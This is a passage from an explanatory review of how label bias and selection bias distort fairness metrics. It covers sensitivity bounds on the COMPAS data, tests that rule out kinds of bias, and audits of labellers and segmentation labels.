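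Wick and colleagues also varied selection bias while keeping label bias at 20%. They made qualified members of the protected group less common in the training data but not in the test data. A standard model became unfair to the protected group. Two models, which used the training data to equalize acceptance rates, overcorrected and became unfair to the other group.

One of those two models used reweighing, which worked well against selection bias in Legast and colleagues' experiments. The two studies' results may differ because Wick and colleagues' training data contained both selection bias and label bias. Favier and colleagues, who reanalysed the earlier results, concluded that reweighing corrects selection bias but not label bias.

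Wick and colleagues proposed a model that learns from labelled training data but equalizes acceptance rates on a separate, unlabelled set of people. Its training objective includes the penalty

η × (average prediction for protected group − average prediction for other group)²

where η sets how much weight fairness gets. This model kept acceptance rates almost equal at every level of selection bias. However, it needs an unlabelled sample that is free of selection bias. NeurIPS's reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), published by the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, include the objection that this is a critical limitation. The conference's summary of the reviews says that the reviewers found the experiments weak but the ideas unusually interesting.

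### Biased training data and biased test data

Some biases distort a fairness check much more than they damage the model. In Legast and colleagues' experiments, label bias in the training data made models much less accurate and less fair on fair test data. Random selection did little harm beyond reducing the amount of data. Self-selection and malicious selection also had little effect on models trained on the large OULAD datasets, except when malicious selection was extreme.

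Whether the models learned well despite the bias depended on how informative their features were. When Legast and colleagues removed the records of students' online activity, leaving only background information such as region and education, the models relied more on sex, and self-selection and malicious selection made them noticeably less fair. An auditor with a biased sample could therefore get a false alarm about a model that had learned well, or correctly detect a problem in one that had not.

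Ceccon and colleagues also found that label bias did more damage than underrepresentation. When they removed the whole disadvantaged group from the training data but kept it in the test data, the gap in true positive rates between men and women rose from 8 to 21 points in the Adult income data and from 1 to 6 points in the chest X-rays. Mislabelling all of the group's positive cases widened both gaps far more. In the other six comparisons, removing the group narrowed the gap or hardly changed it.

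They warn that label bias can go unnoticed when the training and test data share it. If good data on a disadvantaged group is scarce, they recommend giving testing priority over training when deciding how to use it. Legast and colleagues' results support this even under some forms of selection bias, provided enough good data remains to train the model.

### Is planted bias realistic?

Planted bias is usually simpler than real bias. Hinnefeld and colleagues gave each race a single cut-off, and Legast and colleagues subtracted the same number of marks from every member of a group before adding noise. Real assessors might penalise only people with foreign diplomas. Real data can also contain several biases at once, whereas these studies mostly added one at a time, except in Hinnefeld and colleagues' combined datasets and Wick and colleagues' second experiment.

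Even these simple penalties differ from random label errors. Lowering every boy's grade changes the labels of boys who only just passed, and a model is more likely to reject them than boys with high grades. The section on label bias showed that the measured true positive rate for boys is then too high, so a model can pass the equal opportunity test when it should fail.

Small changes in how researchers add bias can also change whether the measured gap is too large or too small. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, the researchers enlarged half of the women's reference outlines in the celebrity photographs and measured a gap between men and women of 8.3 points, although the true gap was 1.7. When they shrank three-quarters of the outlines instead, the measured gap was smaller than the true one. A single experiment with added bias is therefore weak evidence about which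 way a metric will err on real data.

One answer is to find data with naturally biased labels and a better set of labels for comparison. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* uses breast cancer scans that have both machine-made and expert outlines of each tumour. The researchers trained a model on equal numbers of younger, middle-aged and older patients. The average overlap between the model's outlines and the machine-made ones was 5.6 points lower for younger patients than for older ones. The gap was 4.0 points when the model was compared with the experts' outlines, so the biased labels exaggerated it by 40%.

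They also calculated what they call demographic parity, based on the share of patients in each group for whom the model's outline was good enough. The gap was 10.6 points with the machine-made outlines and 8.0 with the experts'. Demographic parity avoids label bias only if the outcome it compares does not depend on labels. Label bias could distort these results because the researchers used the reference outlines to decide which of the model's outlines were good enough.

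A second objection is that researchers treat the original data as a fair baseline, although nobody knows whether it is fair. Legast and colleagues acknowledge that their student records may contain bias, but reply that the experiments still show how metrics behave when data departs from the original records, if those records are assumed to represent a fair world.

This reply is convincing for the comparison between test sets. If lowering boys' grades changes equalized odds but not demographic parity, that remains true even if the original grades were biased. The reply is less convincing for the results on repairs, because those depend on what counts as the right answer. Legast and colleagues chose datasets in which men and women had similar pass rates, which favours methods that make the groups' outcomes equal. The similar pass rates also help explain why demographic parity and equalized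 odds improved together in their experiments, since the two metrics conflict when base rates differ.

Wick and colleagues tested what happens without this assumption by leaving the different base rates in the COMPAS data. Equalizing acceptance rates then reduced accuracy when label bias was low and improved it only when the bias was strong enough. They leave practitioners to judge whether the assumption of equal groups fits their own data.

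## How much hidden bias would overturn a fairness result?

The researchers in the previous section could measure how much bias distorted a metric because they had an unaltered copy of the data. An auditor usually has only the data that may be biased, but can still suppose that some share of the labels is wrong, work out every value the true metric could then have, and repeat the calculation for larger shares. This is a sensitivity analysis, and its most useful result is often a tipping point, the smallest amount of hidden bias that could change the verdict. If a model could fail a fairness test with only 1% of the labels wrong, passing the test means little unless the auditor has good reason to believe that fewer than 1% are wrong.

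*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) borrows the idea from studies of cause and effect, where researchers often report how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn their result.

### Calculating the range

Fogliato and colleagues study tools that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The recorded label is a new arrest, and the true label is a new offence. "Positive" now means the bad outcome, so a false positive is someone the tool flags as high risk who does not reoffend. To keep the algebra simple, they assume that police make no false arrests. The only label errors are then hidden reoffenders, who commit a new offence but are not arrested.

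Suppose the file for one group contains these shares:

| | Not flagged | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest recorded | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Arrest recorded | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The recorded false positive rate is 0.10 / 0.60, or 16.7%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag, which is 1 minus the true positive rate. Here it is 0.15 / 0.40, or 37.5%. The positive predictive value is 0.25 / 0.35, or 71.4%.

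Now suppose that hidden reoffenders make up 0.05 of the group. They are all in the top row, and correcting their labels moves them to the bottom row of the same column. If f is the part of the 0.05 that the tool flagged, then

true FPR = (0.10 − f) / (0.60 − 0.05)

true FNR = (0.15 + 0.05 − f) / (0.40 + 0.05)

true PPV = (0.25 + f) / 0.35

The auditor doesn't know f, which can be anything from 0 to 0.05. Putting in the two extremes gives the range for each metric:

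| | Recorded | Tool flagged no hidden reoffenders | Tool flagged all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 16.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| False negative rate | 37.5% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% |

The general bounds follow in the same way. Let TP, FP, FN and TN be the recorded shares of the group in each cell, and h the hidden share:

(FP − h) / (FP + TN − h) ≤ true FPR ≤ FP / (FP + TN − h)

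FN / (FN + TP + h) ≤ true FNR ≤ (FN + h) / (FN + TP + h)

TP / (TP + FP) ≤ true PPV ≤ (TP + h) / (TP + FP)

These limits hold as long as h is no larger than either cell in the top row. They are as tight as possible without further assumptions, because each limit occurs under some arrangement of hidden reoffenders.

The width of each range is h divided by the share of the group that the metric covers after the correction. In the example, the widths are 0.05 / 0.55, 0.05 / 0.45 and 0.05 / 0.35, or about 9, 11 and 14 points. The same number of wrong labels therefore creates more uncertainty in a metric that covers fewer people.

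A fairness result compares the first group with a second. If the second group has accurate records and a false positive rate of 16.7%, the recorded data show no gap, but the first group's true rate could be 7.6 points lower or 1.5 points higher. If the table above describes both groups and each has 5% hidden reoffenders, the true gap could be up to 9.1 points in either direction. Fogliato and colleagues mostly treat one group's records as accurate. Their calculation can also represent how much more hidden reoffending one group has than the other.

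### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known fairness dispute shows how much can depend on hidden reoffenders. The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS scores mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score from 5 to 10 as higher risk. For defendants with two years of follow-up, they found:

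| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two error rates, both of which made the tool look harsher on Black defendants. Northpointe, now called Equivant, objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics did not account for the groups' different base rates. The company also cited the similar predictive values and what it called "accuracy equity", meaning that the score ranked people about equally well in both groups.

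Because the recorded base rates differed, the two kinds of metric had to conflict. Many readers concluded that the unequal error rates were only a by-product of the difference in reoffending and might disappear if the groups reoffended equally often.

Both sides, however, used arrests to measure offending. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, find that most research on risk assessment tools still effectively treats arrest as an unbiased measure of offending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) calls the substitution of rearrest for reoffending a flaw in COMPAS and argues for correcting the difference between their likelihoods.

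The arrest data also had ordinary errors. ProPublica matched people by name and date of birth, and estimated from 400 random cases that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later identified an important error in the two-year datasets, which many other researchers had used.

### If both groups reoffended equally often

Fogliato and colleagues tested the idea that equal offending would remove the disparities. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the Black defendants' records are accurate and the true rates are equal, then 12% of white defendants are hidden reoffenders. In ProPublica's counts, that is 296 people. The bounds then give the following rates for white defendants, depending on how many of the 296 had higher scores:

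| | Black, recorded | White, recorded | White, none of the 296 flagged | White, 40% flagged | White, all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 29% | 19% | 4% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 60% | 51% | 37% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 59% | 73% | 94% |

Neither error rate becomes equal across the groups, whatever share of the hidden reoffenders COMPAS flagged. The gap in false positive rates shrinks only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of them, the rate at which it flagged white defendants with no new arrest. The gap in false negative rates shrinks only if it flagged more than 52%, the rate for white defendants with a new arrest. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one gap must grow, and between 23% and 52% both do. The near-equality in predictive values that Northpointe relied on would also disappear at most possible flagging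 rates.

Equal offence rates are an assumption here, not something Fogliato and colleagues claim to have found. But the calculation refutes the argument that equal offending would make the disparities go away. Fogliato and colleagues also think COMPAS is unlikely to flag hidden reoffenders more often than recorded ones. If they are right, the true gap in false negative rates is larger than the recorded one.

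ProPublica's critics had also argued that COMPAS was calibrated across races. Fogliato and colleagues checked this with a chi-squared test, which compares the counts at each of the ten score levels with the counts expected if race made no difference. The test showed no sign of miscalibration (p = 0.49). They then searched for the smallest number of hidden white reoffenders that would make the test reject calibration. Twenty, fewer than 1% of the white defendants, were enough if all had a score of 8.

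That arrangement is contrived. The search put all the hidden reoffenders at a score of 8 because the two groups' recorded rates already differed most there. When the researchers capped the hidden share at 10% of the reoffenders at each score level, the number needed rose only to 30, spread over scores of 6, 7 and 8. But failing the test shows only that a difference is detectable, and the difference may still be small.

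A second test, which uses a regression to check whether race helps predict arrest once the score is known, gives stronger evidence. If hidden reoffenders made up 4% of white defendants, COMPAS could fail this test, depending on which defendants they were. At about 7%, it would fail whichever defendants they were, and 7% is well short of the 12% that would equalise the offence rates.

The claim of accuracy equity is harder to assess. Northpointe measured it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The recorded AUC is about 0.69 for both races. With 5% hidden reoffenders, the true AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. With 12%, it could be anywhere from 0.51, which is barely better than guessing, to 0.84.

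### A failure that hidden offences could explain

Hidden bias can also explain a failed test. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had reported that its risk tool appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have that tool, so they built one from the commission's data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. Their tool also appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk, and it clearly failed the chi-squared test.

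The paper says in two places that the tool overestimates risk for white offenders, but in another that it underestimates their risk. Overestimation must be the correct description. In the regression, white offenders had fewer arrests than Black offenders with the same score, and adding hidden white reoffenders brought the two groups closer together. If the tool had underestimated white offenders' risk, adding hidden reoffenders would have widened the gap.

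The data recorded 13,552 white reoffenders. Another 1,001 hidden ones, mostly in the upper half of the scores, would be enough to make the tool appear calibrated. The share of white reoffenders missing from the records would then be

1,001 / (13,552 + 1,001) = 6.9%

Unequal arrests could explain the recorded miscalibration if police missed only about one white reoffender in 15 while recording every Black one. The obvious repair, lowering white offenders' scores, would widen the racial gap in scores. If the miscalibration does come from unequal arrests, the repair would also make the tool better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting offences. The 6.9% figure does not show that unequal arrests caused the miscalibration, since the hidden reoffenders would also need to have roughly the right scores. But the recorded miscalibration is weak grounds for the repair unless somebody can rule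 out a difference in arrest rates of that size.

### Calculating bounds for other biases

Fogliato and colleagues had to derive new algebra for each metric. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated the work with causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from each variable to the variables it can affect. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw a graph of how the file differs from the population of interest. For label bias, the graph contains both the true and the recorded label, and an arrow from group to the recorded label allows errors to depend on group. For selection bias, it contains a variable for whether a person is in the file.
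2. Choose a number for the amount of bias, such as the share of labels that are wrong or the share of people who are missing. Add any other facts, for example that there are no false arrests.
3. Have a computer search through every causal model that fits the graph, the file and the assumptions, and report the lowest and highest value of the metric. Then repeat the search with more bias.

The auditor needs only each person's group, recorded label and decision, not the features the model used. If the search stops early, the bounds are still valid but may be wider than necessary. Fawkes and colleagues checked the method on COMPAS data, and it reproduced the bounds that Fogliato and colleagues had derived by hand.

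They applied it to label bias, selection bias and what they call extra-classificatory policies, which are an organisation's other decisions that affect the outcome. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest may cause more people in that group to default, and the group will then look riskier in the repayment records.

To see how common the three problems are, they reviewed standard datasets in fairness research and judged which problems each would have if an organisation used it for a real decision. They report label bias in 69% of the datasets, and selection bias and policy bias in 85% each. Every dataset had at least one problem, and 61% had all three. The paper gives the number of datasets as 14, but its appendix rates only 12. Based on those 12, the figures would be 75% for label bias, 92% each for selection and policy bias, and 67% for all three. These are judgements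 about whether a bias is present and don't measure how large it is.

### Which metrics are most fragile?

Fawkes and colleagues then compared the metrics on 14 datasets, some of which don't involve a real decision. They trained 18 models on each dataset, one for each combination of three model types and six fairness constraints. They calculated how large the true gap between groups could be as they increased each bias, and averaged the results.

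Demographic parity was the most robust to hidden bias, and predictive parity was the least. Gaps in false positive and false negative rates fell in between. Equalized odds was less robust than either gap alone because it takes the larger of the two, so it becomes unreliable if either one does.

Much of this ranking follows from how many people each metric covers. Demographic parity covers everyone and uses no labels, and missing people can distort it only by a limited amount. If a model accepts half the people in a group's file and 5% of the group is missing, the true acceptance rate must be between 47.5% and 52.5%. Predictive parity covers only the people the model flags. If it flags 5% of a group, label errors in 5% of the group could affect everyone flagged, so the true predictive value could be anything from 0% to 100%. Fawkes and colleagues also found that predictive parity was more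 fragile in datasets with unbalanced groups or outcomes.

The ranking is an average, and no single order held in every case. Predictive parity among flagged people was the most fragile metric on Adult, COMPAS and several other datasets. On German, Ricci (a set of promotion records), the law school data and the student data, the most fragile metrics tended to be the gap in false negative rates and predictive parity among people the model does not flag. A metric that is robust to hidden bias can still be the wrong choice, as demographic parity may be when base rates really differ.

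Combinations of biases can be worse. Fawkes and colleagues trained a model to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult income data, then allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of people to be missing. The true gap could then be as large as 100 points, the maximum, so satisfying equalized odds on the observed data put no limit on how unfair the model could be. This is possible because the 5% applies to the whole dataset, and the errors can all fall in one small group. If women with high incomes made up 4% of the records, for example, 5% label error could make all their labels wrong.

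In other tests on the same data, the combined effect of the two biases was roughly the sum of their separate effects for false positive and false negative rates, but smaller than the sum for predictive parity.

### Are the ranges too wide to use?

An auditor learns very little from knowing that a gap is between zero and 100 points. Fogliato and colleagues concede that their bounds are probably too cautious, because the extremes require the tool to have flagged all the hidden reoffenders or none of them. In their simulations, where the chance of arrest rose or fell with a person's risk, the tool always flagged some hidden reoffenders and missed others.

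A wide range can still be conclusive if every value in it leads to the same verdict. The ranges for COMPAS were very wide at 12% hidden reoffenders, but none of them allowed equal error rates. The bounds can also show differences between models. Fogliato and colleagues compared four models on the COMPAS data. For the two that developers had adjusted towards equal opportunity, some arrangements of hidden reoffenders would give equal true error rates once the hidden share passed 8%. For an ordinary regression and for COMPAS with a higher cut-off, no arrangement would give equal rates even at 20%.

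*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) gives another example of a verdict that did not change under the hidden bias tested. It estimates the direct effect of sex on an outcome and sets a limit of 0.05. The researchers then allowed for hidden confounding, an unrecorded factor related to both sex and the outcome, at a range of strengths the paper describes as modest. Even at the strongest setting, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was about 0.21, so the system still failed.

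That interval includes sampling error, which the bounds of Fogliato and colleagues leave out. Leaving it out can mislead an auditor about where the uncertainty comes from. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), hiding some people's group membership changed the fairness method that an audit recommended in 37% of comparisons. But repeating the audit with complete data, new random settings and a new sample of records changed the recommendation in 54%. An auditor who ran only the first test might blame the missing data for changes that also occur with complete data.

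### Narrowing the range with outside evidence

Assumptions about a particular field can make the ranges much narrower. In American policing, the right assumption seems to depend on the offence, so it would be a poor choice to assume the same hidden share for all offences. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests that unequal enforcement is not a major factor there. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), which covers violent crime in 16 US states, reports that racial disparities in the chance of arrest vary in size and direction from one crime to another.

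In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) used such evidence to replace the worst case with an estimate. They calculated scores from four risk tools for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Among people of similar age, the same sex and similar arrest records, Black people's scores were higher than white people's by 0.5 to 2.8% of the scoring range, depending on the tool.

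They then used two national surveys, one on drug use and one of crime victims, to estimate how often each type of offence leads to an arrest in each demographic group. Dividing arrests by the arrest rate gives the number of offences, so 10 arrests at a rate of 20% imply 50 offences. When they added the estimated unrecorded offences to people's histories and matched people again, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0%. Matching people on arrests had hidden most of this gap, because the same number of arrests could represent fewer offences by a Black person. These figures are more useful than a worst-case range, but they depend on how accurate the surveys are and how the researchers distributed the unrecorded offences among individuals.

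Assumptions without outside evidence are less reliable. Fogliato and colleagues tried two existing methods of estimating the hidden share from the COMPAS data alone. One assumes that people's features completely determine whether they reoffend. The other assumes only that some people are certain to reoffend. With the same type of model, the first method gave a hidden share of 55% for white reoffenders, and the second gave 13%. Fogliato and colleagues attributed the unreliable results to poor models and to assumptions that are unlikely to be true.

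### When an assumption gives false security

Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can make a sensitivity analysis "dangerously misleading". In their COMPAS analysis, they removed the arrow from people's features to the recorded label, which amounts to assuming that the hidden reoffenders in each group are a random sample of that group's reoffenders. The range for the false negative rate then shrank to the recorded value, however many reoffenders were hidden. In the worked example at the start of this section, the same assumption gives a false negative rate of exactly 37.5%, a false positive rate of 12.5% and a predictive value of 80.4%.

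This precision comes entirely from the assumption, which can be wrong. For example, the employer whose assessors marked down foreign diplomas had a model that, according to the file, accepted 80% of qualified people in both groups. If an auditor learned that the assessors had mislabelled 200 qualified people in group B, and assumed that the errors were random, the auditor's estimate of group B's true positive rate would stay at exactly 80% and the model would pass equal opportunity.

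Without the assumption that labeling errors are random, the model fails the fairness test. Group B has 300 people recorded as qualified, of whom the model accepted 240, and another 200 who are qualified but recorded as unqualified. The model accepted only 50 of the people recorded as unqualified, so it accepted at most 50 of these 200. Its true positive rate for group B is therefore between 240 / 500 and 290 / 500, or 48% to 58%, far below group A's 80%. The data also contradict the assumption, because if the errors were random, the model would have accepted about 160 of the 200.

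Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, then adding others, so that the analyst can see which ones the result depends on and decide whether they are realistic. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly says that an evaluation gains support if its result holds under several plausible assumptions about how the recorded outcome relates to the true one. In the employer's case, the verdict changes from a fail to a pass when the auditor assumes random errors, so the auditor would need to find out how the assessors made their mistakes before relying on the pass.

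## Can one find out which bias the data contain?

An auditor can sometimes rule out a kind of bias from the data alone, but confirming one almost always requires outside evidence, such as a second set of labels for some of the same people.

### What the file can rule out

In the model of label bias that Favier and colleagues use, the chance m that a qualified person is wrongly labelled negative and the chance w of the opposite mistake depend only on group. If qualified people are more likely than unqualified people to get a positive label, this has a consequence that an auditor can check. Among members of a group who share the same features, the proportion with positive labels must lie between that group's w and 1 − m. For example, if every man with a doctorate has a positive label, m must be zero for men, because otherwise some of these men would have negative labels.

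Theorem 6.1 uses this to limit each group's true base rate:

(recorded rate − lowest rate) / (1 − lowest rate) ≤ true base rate ≤ recorded rate / highest rate

Within each group, every set of people who share the same features has a recorded rate, and the group's range runs from the lowest of these rates to the highest. If the ranges for two groups do not overlap, label bias of this kind cannot have turned equal base rates into the recorded ones.

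Favier and colleagues illustrate the test with two invented datasets, one of 100 people and one of 180, in which the only feature is a person's degree. The table gives the number of people with a positive label.

| | Men (100-person data) | Women (100-person data) | Men (180-person data) | Women (180-person data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
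| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Everyone | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 | 50 of 90 | 40 of 90 |
| Possible true base rate | 5/7 | 10/37 to 15/37 | 1/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 2/3 |

In the 100-person data, none of the men's labels can be wrong, so their true base rate is 5/7, or 71%. A third of the women with doctorates have a negative label, so up to a third of all qualified women could be wrongly labelled negative. Correcting that many labels would raise the women's rate from 27% to 41%, still below the men's. In the 180-person data, the possible ranges of the men's and women's true base rates overlap from 1/3 to 2/3, so the true rates could be equal and label bias could explain the difference in the labels.

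Theorem 6.6 gives a test for label bias under the other version of the fair world, in which men and women with the same degree have the same chance of being qualified. Each group's recorded rates are then a straight-line function of the same true rates, so the women's rates must be a straight-line function of the men's. The 100-person data pass, because the women's rate at each degree is exactly two-thirds of the men's. The 180-person data fail, because men with master's degrees and men with doctorates have the same recorded rate while women with those degrees have different rates, so no straight line fits all three degrees.

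Selection bias changes odds rather than rates, so Theorem 6.8 requires the women's recorded odds to be the same multiple of the men's at every degree level. Neither dataset meets this condition. In the 100-person data, the odds for people with master's degrees are 3 for men and 1 for women, but for people with doctorates they are infinite for men and 2 for women.

| Assumption | 100-person data | 180-person data |
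|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates, then label bias | Ruled out | Possible |
| Equal base rates, then selection bias | Possible | Possible |
| Same chance at the same degree, then label bias | Possible | Ruled out |
| Same chance at the same degree, then selection bias | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Favier and colleagues prove in Theorem 6.3 that no data can rule out the combination in the second row. Someone who believes in equal base rates can therefore explain any gap by supposing that the people missing from the data account for it. In the 100-person data, if no men are missing, equal base rates would require qualified women to be about a seventh as likely as unqualified women to be included. An auditor might find that implausible, but would have to judge it from how the organisation collected the data.

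Data that pass a test are consistent with its assumption, but the assumption may still be false. The 100-person data could arise because a third of qualified women were wrongly recorded as failing or because most qualified women never entered the file. A failure is evidence only against bias whose errors are random within a group, because the theorems assume such errors. If an employer's assessors marked down foreign diplomas, its data could fail the test for label bias even though the labels are biased.

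The tests also need the exact probability of a positive label for every combination of features, which nobody has. Theorem 6.1 is particularly sensitive to errors in these probabilities because it uses the highest and lowest ones. Suppose a dataset has many combinations of features, each with five people and an 80% probability of a positive label. By chance, about a third of the combinations will show five positive labels out of five, and an auditor who treated these observed rates as the true probabilities would conclude that no qualified person had been mislabelled. Favier and colleagues call some of their conditions unrealistically strict and suggest looser versions, such as changing the recorded sex in a model's inputs and checking whether the new scores are roughly a straight-line function of the old ones.

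### Measures aimed at one bias

Ceccon and colleagues take a more practical approach and calculate a separate number for each of three problems. For underrepresentation, they subtract the disadvantaged group's share of the file from the advantaged group's share. For proxies, they reuse their measure of how well the other features reveal a person's group. Their measure for label bias, separation difference, rests on the idea that wrong labels make a group's positives and negatives harder to tell apart:

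½ × [(AUC within A − AUC within B) + (AUC of A's positives against B's negatives − AUC of B's positives against A's negatives)]

Here A is the advantaged group, and each AUC is again the chance that a positive scores higher than a negative. A high result suggests label errors in group B.

Ceccon and colleagues tested the measures by adding known amounts of each bias to seven datasets. They biased the test data too, as it would be in practice, which they had not done in their experiments on model fairness. Each measure mostly responded to the bias it was meant to detect and stayed flat when they added the others. The exception was COMPAS, where separation difference barely rose however many labels they flipped.

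The measures also helped predict which repair would work. In the Adult income data, marital status had strong proxies and a high separation difference, and removing the feature most closely related to it made a model much fairer. In the Folktables employment data, where the proxies for race were weak, the same repair had almost no effect.

These results are encouraging for random errors, since the experiments flipped labels at random within a group. But the measure can miss errors that a model can learn. In the earlier example, the employer's model accepted exactly the people whom the file listed as qualified, so every AUC is 100% and the separation difference is zero, even if assessors wrongly failed 200 people. The measure can also give a false alarm when one group's outcomes are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the labels. Ceccon and colleagues give no thresholds for too much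 bias, and concede that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

According to the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022), researchers mostly look for selection bias by comparing the distribution of people in a dataset with the distribution they expected. One comparison found that public collections of face photographs contained far too many white faces. This method works for recorded features that have a reference population, but it reveals little about whether the missing people were qualified.

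An auditor can learn more by asking how people got into the file. Fawkes and colleagues judged standard datasets this way. One dataset came from phone calls, so it covers only people who answered. They saw no reason to expect selection bias in a medical dataset drawn from the pool of patients on whom doctors would use the model. This reasoning takes little work and can identify a problem that no calculation on the file would find, but it does not show how large the problem is.

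### Comparing labellers' standards

When people assign the labels, an auditor can compare some of their decisions with an expert's. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that a team at Facebook developed for this. In its example, labellers decide whether posts break a policy against bullying, and an expert on the policy judges some of the same posts. The team treats the expert's decisions as true labels. A "positive" is a post that breaks the policy.

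Comparing labellers' error rates for posts by different groups is an unreliable test for bias, because easy cases distort the rates. Nobody mistakes a birthday greeting for bullying, so a group that posts many greetings will have a low false positive rate even if labellers are harsh about its doubtful posts. Bakalar and colleagues instead want to know how likely a policy violation must be before labellers flag a post.

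They estimate this with signal detection theory, a model of human judgement from psychology. It assumes that each post gives the labeller an impression of some strength, and that the labeller flags the post if the impression exceeds a cut-off t. The strengths follow one bell curve for harmless posts and another of the same width for bullying posts. The distance between the centres of the curves, d′, measures how easily labellers can tell the two kinds of post apart. If Φ⁻¹ is the function that converts a share of the standard bell curve into a position on it, then

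t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

c = (1 − p) / p × exp(−t × d′ + d′² / 2)

implied threshold = 1 / (1 + c)

where p is the share of the group's posts that are bullying. The ratio c is the number of harmless posts that labellers are in effect willing to flag to avoid missing one bullying post.

Suppose labellers wrongly flag 5% of harmless posts and miss 40% of bullying posts, and that these rates are the same for groups A and B. In both groups t is 1.64 and d′ is 1.90. If 20% of group A's posts are bullying and only 10% of group B's, c is 1.07 for group A and 2.40 for group B. The implied thresholds are 48% for group A and 29% for group B, so labellers flag group B's posts at a much lower probability of bullying than group A's, even though the error rates are equal.

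A platform might deliberately choose different thresholds for different groups, for example because bullying by one group does more harm. Bakalar and colleagues argue that if errors are equally harmful whichever group they affect, the thresholds should be the same.

The method has several weaknesses. It takes error rates as inputs, so easy cases can still distort the answer if the strengths do not follow two bell curves. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of a mixture of obviously harmless, obviously bullying and truly ambiguous posts. A low d′ for one group is also hard to interpret, because the group's posts could be difficult to judge or labellers could be rushing them. The expert's decisions can reveal that labellers misapply a policy, but not that the policy is unfair or that the expert shares the labellers' prejudice.

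### Using a model to find suspicious labels

Because expert time is expensive, researchers have tried to find biased labels without expert labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* proposes such an audit and tests it on the celebrity photographs in which the measured gap shrank while the true gap grew.

The audit splits the images into five parts and predicts the outlines in each part with a model trained on the other four. It then flags every pixel for which the model confidently predicts a different label from the one in the data. A prediction counts as confident if its probability is at least the average probability that the model gives the predicted label on pixels that carry it in the data. Dividing the number of flagged pixels by the size of the object gives a suspected error rate for each image, which the auditor can average by group. The audit also records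 whether the labeled outlines tend to be larger or smaller than the model's.

On the celebrity photographs, the suspected error rate for men stayed around 3%, as it should have, since the researchers had not altered the men's outlines. For women it rose from 3.1% with unaltered outlines to 9.3% when the researchers had shrunk a quarter of them and 15.0% when they had shrunk half. The audit also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

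It became weaker when the researchers shrank every woman's outline. The model then had only small outlines of women to learn from and learned to draw them that way, so its outlines differed from the labels less often. Separation difference has the same weakness. A method that relies on a model trained on the suspect labels works best when some of those labels are still right.

Two other datasets gave less clear results. In images of cells, the researchers replaced some careful outlines with looser ones. This changed only about 4% of the pixels, and the suspected error rate went from 10.1% to 9.9%. In photographs of skin lesions, the suspected error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers added any bias. The labels for darker skin may have been worse, or the lesions may have been harder to outline, and the audit cannot distinguish between the two.

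Knowing which group has the better labels matters for repairing the bias. The researchers built a model that learns each group's labelling style and then outlines everyone in the style of the group with better labels. When half of the women's outlines had been shrunk and the researchers specified which group had the better labels, the model reduced the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5. When the model chose the group based on how easily it learned each group's labels, the gap fell only to 4.2. The researchers recommend asking an expert to check the choice.

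### When a machine makes the reference labels

Many medical datasets combine a few outlines drawn by experts with many drawn by a machine. Two studies compared audits of the same model against both kinds and found different distortions.

*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* uses breast scans of 1,506 patients. The machine-made outlines overlapped well with the experts' outlines less often for younger patients. The rate for patients aged 40 or under was about 70% of the rate for those aged 55 or over.

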